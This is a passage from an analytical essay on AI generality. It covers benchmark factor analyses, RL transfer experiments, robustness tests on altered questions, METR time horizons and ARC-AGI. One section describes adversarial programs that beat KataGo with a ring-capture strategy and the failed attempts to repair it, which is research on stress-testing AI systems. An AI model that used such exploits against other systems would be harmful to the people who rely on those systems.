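Someone who scores 1 on all three tests gets $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ on the first component. Someone who scores 1, 0 and −1 gets 0, the same as a person who is average at everything. The first component therefore measures overall level, and the other two describe a person's strengths and weaknesses.

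If $K$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the first principal component explains $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$ of the variance. For $r = 0.7$, this is 80 percent with three tests but only 72.5 percent with twelve. A small set of tests makes the general factor look stronger, so we can't directly compare percentages from studies that used different numbers of tests.

### The factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac did the first large study of this kind on language models. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance in scores.

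The general factor was stronger in the models than in people, partly because the tests were more reliable. Models don't get tired, so their tests can include thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability. But the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test are similar too, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. The final filter removed duplicates by comparing the models' names and sizes, but models with different names can be modified copies of the same original. The count of 591 models therefore probably overstates the amount of independent evidence.

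Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54 between score and number of weights. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or what they call achievement, meaning knowledge and skill a model picked up from its training data.

Krakauer studied how the factor changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks. These were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond.

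| Models compared | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The first figure is too high as a measure of common ability because newer models are better at nearly everything. Children's height and vocabulary correlate for a similar reason, as both increase with age. To correct for this, Krakauer estimated how fast each benchmark's scores rose and used only how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. All ten correlations stayed positive, so even among models released at about the same time, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

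Krakauer's explanation for the rise and fall is that the leading companies all took the same approach in 2023, then began to specialise in spring 2024. In 2023 they built larger networks and trained them on more text, so their models differed mainly in scale. Later, some companies trained models specifically for code, some let them reason for longer before answering, and some gave them tools or used designs that activate only part of the network at a time.

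The fall is less certain than Krakauer suggests. It depends on two groups of seven models. He argues that each period is too short for a shared trend to explain it, but the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so steady improvement would have inflated the earlier figure more. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent, and as benchmarks approach saturation, chance matters more, which lowers correlations even without specialisation. The share later fell to 64 percent on a set of four benchmarks, but with only four models he couldn't test whether that drop was meaningful.

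Krakauer also reports that after removing the general factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, and takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of how the factor is removed. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once we subtract it, each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, and a high one forces others to be low. If the remaining scores are equally variable across benchmarks, their average correlation must be about −1/4, close to the −0.24 he found. The pattern may still show which benchmarks go together, since MATH paired with GPQA and GSM8K with HumanEval, but the negative correlations are weak evidence of a trade-off.

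Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider range of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Epoch had to estimate missing scores from models with similar results, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the title, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

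In a separate analysis, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding were unrelated skills, we would expect a much larger drop. Epoch warns that these correlations are often based on few models, and that they are higher for benchmarks that cover models released over many years.

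This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as Epoch AI explains, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch uses models tested on several to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher index values. An S-shaped curve for each benchmark converts an index value into an expected score. The index can track progress after single benchmarks saturate, but no value on it shows that a model has reached general intelligence.

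### One ability or one budget?

The *Claudiness* essay describes two possible worlds that would produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models get better at everything only because customers want many abilities and companies pay to develop them all.

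A made-up case shows why we can't use a factor to tell these apart. Suppose mathematics, law and programming are separate skills, so that training in one never helps with another. Each company spreads its budget over all three, but some companies have much bigger budgets than others. If spending explains 70 percent of the variation on each test, and unrelated luck explains the rest, then every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. This gives the same matrix as the worked example, so the first component accounts for 80 percent of the variance even though no skill has carried over to another.

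Shared training data could have the same effect, because nearly all language models learn from overlapping internet text. The factor would also be weaker in studies that included many specialists like Deep Blue and AlphaGo, rather than only language models.

The factor also reflects only the tests in the sample. A task that nobody has scored can't affect it, and neither can a task on which every model scores zero, because those scores don't vary. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general component predicts scores on a benchmark of something unusual. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

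The essay treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The essay treats companies' heavy spending on specialised training tasks as stronger evidence, although they might spend the money even if such training carried over well to other tasks. In a contingent world, scores could keep rising as long as companies could afford data and computing power for each new skill. Their models would win at more and more objectives, but this training would help little with tasks that nobody had paid for.

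### Training one skill and testing another

Experiments can help determine, better than correlations can, whether high scores on many tests reflect one general ability. Researchers train one model on a single subject and measure how its other scores change.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. But these models differed in many ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had only been pre-trained. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and another on the same problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers.

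| Test | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
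| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Detecting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies got much better at mathematics, the imitating copy by almost as much as the RL copy. The RL copy also improved on all eight other tests, whereas the imitating copy got worse on six of them. The RL copy's gains are direct evidence against the view that optimising for a score improves little beyond the scored task, although the imitating copy's results show that training can come close to that outcome.

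Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did. When they asked for a resignation email, 14 tokens in the RL copy's response had a different rank than the original model gave them, compared with 158 in the imitating copy's response. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which suit a hard problem but not a short email.

The size of the transfer is harder to judge. The planning test accounts for about two-thirds of the RL copy's average gain on the four tests, which range from science to health care, and imitation raised the planning score more than RL did. A model that has only been pre-trained often fails to answer in the form a test requires. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form, which would help on any test.

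A later experiment makes the result look less general. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL on mathematics problems from the same collection to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models improved at mathematics, but this did not reliably predict better results elsewhere. On many other tasks, one model got better while the other got worse. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so it may have had less to gain from learning how to answer. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance on every other task.

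Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the language model more likely to use strategies that worked on the training problems, including on similar problems. Performance on a new task improves if the task needs one of those strategies and drops if it needs one that training has made rare. On this account, neither the deep nor the contingent world is quite right, because the same training can help with one unrelated task and harm another.

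In several other experiments, models seem to have carried over a way of working. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes training models to solve mathematics problems in multi-turn conversations with a teacher. On programming problems, their first answers were about as good as before, but they made better use of feedback in later turns. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that practice at finding counterexamples to mathematical claims improved scores on four standard reasoning benchmarks. The gains came with RL, not with the imitation stage before it. The training data contained no examples from these benchmarks and did not teach their answer formats, so format is a less likely explanation here than for Huan and colleagues' results.

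*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) tested a much larger model, the trillion-weight Kimi K2.7 Code. After RL on 1,700 coding tasks, the model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it rose from 67.4 to 82.0 percent. On SWE-Marathon, where each task is to build a complete system over several hours, it went from completing 1 task in 20 to 5 in 20, although none of the training tasks were that long.

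Before training, the model often came close to succeeding. On one benchmark of new software features, half of its failed attempts passed at least 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. After training, it was better at checking every requirement and at not breaking code that already worked. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned how to finish a job.

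These were all coding benchmarks, so the result shows transfer within a field. But the same group reports that training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. All three authors work for Surge AI, which created the coding tasks used for training, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

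Even when RL raises scores in other subjects, it may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

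Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average score on a benchmark while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before RL, the model solves the first in 30 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. After RL, it solves the first in 80 percent and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 16 to 40 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, because its chance of failing the second every time is only 0.6 percent ($0.98^{256} \approx 0.006$), but the trained model would solve only the first.

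Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems before RL than after it, given 128 attempts. For the problems that were solved least often, the team read the reasoning behind the correct answers and found at least one sound solution to most of the problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions could enable it to solve new problems.

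This is a serious objection to the idea that RL alone will get a model from its training text to general intelligence. It is less of an objection to RL's practical value, because if a model finds the answer once in 50 attempts, a user without an answer key can't tell which attempt to believe. People also usually count reliability as part of ability, and wouldn't call someone a good surgeon for succeeding once in 50 operations. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggest that longer training or more interaction with an environment might do better.

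Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, RL usually reduced the share of problems a model could solve at least once. But on a task called BoxNet, which Qwen had rarely solved before, RL increased that share from 34 to 51 percent.

They also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after RL, using 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. On one programming problem, for example, the original model compared every pair of positions directly in every attempt, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 attempts.

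Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have found the faster search. If it used an approach 2 percent of the time, none of the 16 attempts would include that approach about 72 percent of the time ($0.98^{16} \approx 0.72$). Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified model, making rare strategies more common is enough to increase the number of problems solved, so even the gain on BoxNet may not have required a new strategy.

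## Do high-scoring systems fail on simple or altered problems?

A system that has an ability should still succeed when an irrelevant detail changes. A child who can work out how many apples Sam has left can do the same for Maria and her pears. One way to look for narrowness is therefore to change only the names, numbers or wording of a problem the system solves. Another is to search for unusual but allowed situations that the system's training did not require it to handle. The most striking result of such a search comes from Go, where programs have been far better than people for years.

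### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks at possible continuations. The search is limited to a set number of visits per move, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

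The team trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. Apart from that, it could only place stones or pass.

The first adversary won on something close to a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the team added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

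Training another adversary against the version with the new rule exposed a much more serious weakness. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds and captures the ring. People can easily see the danger and avoid it. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attack also worked on KataGo without the extra rule:

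| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats those amateurs. This is good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go better overall.

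People can use the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

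### Why nobody had noticed

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. Self-play removes the weaknesses that a program can easily discover by playing itself. But the ring attack is poor strategy against anyone who understands rings, so strong players have little reason to try it, and self-play is unlikely to produce it.

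An average can also hide such a weakness almost completely. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent, loses 97 percent of its games against the ring attack, and faces the attack once in 10,000 games. Its overall win rate is then about 99.99 percent. A reader couldn't tell from that figure that KataGo loses a position a beginner could learn to defend.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against an updated network using 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

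Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first continued the developers' own repair for longer and with more positions. The second consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer suspected that the old type judged groups of stones by a local rule that failed for large groups.

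| Repair | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some form of ring. Another adversary instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no good reason, and it beat the December 2023 version 91 percent of the time at 512 visits.

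The repaired programs learned to handle the attacks they had trained on, but not similar ones. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are about as easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general fact that a ring can be captured.

The repairs helped somewhat. One new adversary beat the nine-round version 81 percent of the time at 512 visits, but only 4 percent of the time at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully repair a Go program. Their results are from 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

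KataGo plays only Go, so it was a narrow system before anyone attacked it. The attacks show that a system can be superhuman on average at a task and still have a basic gap within that task. The contest was arguably unfair, because the main adversary trained for the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor against an opponent that could not change, whereas a person who lost a ring once would watch for rings in the next game. I think the long training and fixed opponent explain how the adversary found the weakness, but not why KataGo had one that human novices can avoid after a short explanation.

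We also can't assume that language models have gaps like this. KataGo learned from games against itself, while language models learn from text written by many people, which covers far more unusual situations.

### Altered questions for language models

The best-known test of this kind for language models is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models generally scored lower when only the numbers changed. When the team added a seemingly relevant remark that didn't affect the answer, such as a note that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average, scores fell by up to 65 percent. The team suspected that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data.

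People make this kind of mistake too. When French researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, many added the two numbers. But we would expect better from an adult who is good at arithmetic, as the models were supposed to be.

Those models are now two years old, but models from later in 2024 still had related problems. *LLM Reliability*, the code page for a paper in *Nature*, lists sensitivity to wording and "difficulty discordance" among the faults that persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Difficulty discordance means that a model's errors don't match what people find hard, so it may solve a difficult problem and fail an easy one.

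*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, also used arithmetic templates, this time to test somewhat newer models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These models are much smaller or cheaper than the leading ones. On some templates they failed systematically rather than at random, with certain numbers in the problem much more likely than others to produce a wrong answer.

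Measuring rare failures like these takes many attempts. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, we need about 300,000 attempts without a failure, since $(1 - 0.00001)^{300{,}000} \approx 0.05$. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of attempts by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on versions likely to cause failures.

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such failures. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) points out that they usually report results for a single wording of each question, and proposes sampling many wordings with the same meaning. This gives a spread of scores, and a wide spread shows that the wording matters. Wrong answer keys also hide failures, as *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* argues. If 3 percent of a benchmark's answers are wrong and a model scores 97 percent, people may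 blame the key for every missing point, although some of the mistakes are the model's own.

### Humanity's First Exam

The best evidence on the newest models comes from a Google DeepMind benchmark of November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes its 544 elementary questions, some with images, which cover 20 basic abilities. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

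The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model attempts each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

The team chose seed questions that were easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and where a wrong answer would look absurd for such a capable model. At least one of five models from earlier in the year also had to fail each question at least once in four attempts.

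The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt. On average, they passed 85.8 percent of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives results for individual models:

| Model | Families passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
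| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

These scores don't isolate the effect of the alterations, because a model can fail a family either by getting the same question wrong on one attempt in four or by failing on one altered version. Still, a model that failed whenever the details changed could not have passed 92.4 percent of families.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that the leading models made significant progress on these questions over the preceding six months. The selection rule may explain a little of this progress. A question could qualify even if only the weakest of the five earlier models got it wrong, so the stronger ones may have answered many of the questions correctly from the start.

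The human results make it harder to use the benchmark as evidence against AI. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8 percent, even though the team had selected questions that people could answer and at least one model had failed.

About 73 percent of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often misread the image and then have little accurate information to reason from. Poor vision limits what a system can do, but errors concentrated in vision are weaker evidence of narrowness than errors spread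 evenly over all 20 abilities would be, since blind people are generally intelligent.

### What 16 out of 16 means

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra's result then implies

$$p^{16} = 0.924, \qquad p = 0.924^{1/16} \approx 0.995.$$

That would be one error in 200 attempts. But the model answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, or about one error in 45. If its errors were independent, it would have passed only about 70 percent of families ($0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$).

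The model did much better than that because its errors cluster on the same questions. Its error rate over 544 questions would be 2.2 percent if it got the same 12 wrong every time and the rest right every time. If those 12 questions were in 12 different families, the model would pass 124 of 136 families, or 91.2 percent, which is close to the real figure. The actual errors are probably spread over more questions, some of which the model gets wrong only some of the time.

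We should expect errors to cluster. All the attempts at a question use the same weights and the same image, so a model that misreads a sign once will probably misread it again. The four questions in a family also need the same skill. Asking again is therefore a poor check for a user, because the second answer will often repeat the mistake. But an engineer can find and study a consistent weakness more easily than a random slip.

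Human errors cluster too, though probably less. If their attempts were independent, raters with 90.8 percent accuracy would get all 16 right only 21 percent of the time.

### Half the time, or four times in five

Reliability is also a problem on long tasks. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about one-eleventh as long.

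METR gets both numbers from an S-shaped curve. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the curve steeper. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58. If we extend the curve to a success rate of 99 percent, we get tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That is far outside the range the curve is meant for, and nobody should take it as a measurement. It does show how flat the curve is.

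A flat curve means that task length only weakly predicts which tasks the model will fail. The model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality penalises this unevenness. A model with a sharp limit would instead complete nearly every task below a certain length and almost none above it. The tasks themselves may cause some of the unevenness, because length is only a rough measure of difficulty and a few tasks may be unclear or broken.

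An 80 percent horizon also doesn't mean that a model would succeed on four out of five attempts at the same task. It might always complete four tasks out of five and never complete the fifth. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra on spreadsheets and financial reports comes closer to measuring consistency. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would need a 91 percent success rate to produce that result ($0.91^5 \approx 0.62$), but as with the families of simple questions, they are unlikely to be independent.

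### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that if a model proves a new theorem and then miscounts four coffee mugs, the miscount does not show that it never understood anything. That conclusion depends, in their view, on a mistaken picture of intelligence as a single scale. If counting mugs were near the bottom of such a scale and proving theorems near the top, failing at the first would show that success at the second was not genuine.

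Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. But they think there are too many goals and environments to combine into one number without making arbitrary choices. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". AI systems have a different architecture and history, so we should expect "strange intelligence" from them, which can combine superhuman insight and surprising errors in the same field.

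Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, and the classifier will give it a wildly wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. On that account, the classifier has learned something different from what a person would have learned. Critics have instead taken the wrong labels as proof that classifiers learn nothing about the objects they label.

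Their argument also applies to success. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad humanlike abilities, just as one bizarre failure doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. As Chollet argues about chess, a skill that indicates wider ability in people need not do so in a machine.

I find this convincing about single errors, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that such errors prove little "on their own". The argument would go too far if it excused any number of failures. By their definition, a system becomes less general with every kind of goal it fails to achieve, however strange or familiar the failures look. So the number and distribution of failures matter.

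### Which errors count against generality

Humans make simple errors too. Some are lapses, such as adding up a column of figures wrongly when tired. People usually get it right when they try again, so we can't infer much about their ability from a lapse. Other errors are illusions, which persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we learn that they are equal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that nobody treats this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

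But a person who knows about the illusion can measure the lines with a ruler and act on the measurement. They still misperceive the lines, but their general ability makes up for it. KataGo had no comparable way to correct its error. The closest was more search, and KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits.

An error is stronger evidence against generality if the system repeats it after someone has pointed it out and given it a way to check its answer, or if fixing the error leaves closely related problems unsolved. If such failures appeared in many unrelated subjects whenever a problem differed slightly from the versions in the training data, I would take that as strong evidence that the system's skills were narrow, whatever its average score.

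KataGo's ring problem fits this description within Go, and the 2024 results on altered arithmetic fit part of it. The best models' results on Humanity's First Exam mostly do not, because the errors are rare and the largest share of them involve images. But the exam allows models only a single turn without tools, so they cannot crop the picture, count again or respond to a correction. It also alters only elementary questions, whereas people cite scores on hard questions as evidence of general intelligence. ExploitBench, whose second version is built from recent software flaws, is closer to the test we would want, although the recent flaws may have been harder. A better test would alter the details of hard problems in mathematics, law and engineering, with experts checking that the difficulty stayed the same.

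## Can AI learn an unfamiliar task as efficiently as a person?

Altering the details of a problem tests how robust a system's existing skills are, but to measure how efficiently it learns new ones, testers must give it tasks it has never seen and track how much practice it needs. Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, has built such tasks since 2019. By September 2026, AI systems had scored above 90 percent on all three versions of his ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) tests.

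### The grid puzzles

A puzzle in version 1 or 2 consists of pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver sees a few of these examples and must then apply the rule to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle, in which 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&2\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&3&0 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3&0&0&0\\ 0&0&2&2\\ 1&0&2&2 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&2&2\\ 0&0&2&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

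$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&3&3&3\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 2&2&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \to \ ?$$

After the first example, the rule might be to keep colour 1, whatever is in the top left corner, or the largest shape. The second example rules out colour 1 and the corner, because both disappear. So the answer is to keep the row of three 3s and delete everything else. Keeping the most common colour would also fit both examples, but it leads to the same answer.

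The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising rules doesn't help much. A solver needs simple ideas such as shape and size, and must drop any guess that an example contradicts. People take about 30 seconds on a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on a version 2 puzzle, which may combine several rules.

AI systems scored poorly on version 1 of ARC-AGI for years. Scores rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024), before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 percent that December. The big gains came from models that reason at length before they answer, not from larger models alone. GPT-4.5 was far bigger than its predecessors but scored only about 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presented version 2 as a new challenge for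 reasoning models. About 18 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 percent on it.

ARC Prize doubts that all of this progress came from better learning. Because a program can check the answers, a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few puzzles are truly new to the model. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the number code for colours from the ARC data files in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The model's training data evidently included ARC data, but this doesn't show how much that raised its score. In remarks to Fast Company, reproduced in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet said he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train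 for version 2.

A high score on version 1 of the ARC-AGI puzzles doesn't require general intelligence, even though the puzzles were designed to measure it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a very small model, with 75 million weights, that was trained only on ARC puzzles and can't do anything except grid puzzles. It solved about 76 percent of the public version 1 puzzles, roughly what o3 had scored on the semi-private ones, and about 17 percent of the version 2 puzzles.

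### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. The prompt for AI models tells them only that they are playing a game, that they should win, and how to submit an action.

At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

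The designers also tried to make outside knowledge useless. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players may still rely on knowing that objects persist and collide, things fall, shapes can be symmetrical and some characters pursue goals. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

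To set a human standard, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each candidate game. It paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Half of all attempts took less than seven and a half minutes.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize left out any game with fewer successes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored only 48 percent.

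### Scoring a level

The score depends on how many actions the player needs to finish each level. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the *ARC-AGI-3* technical report gives the AI's score for the level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

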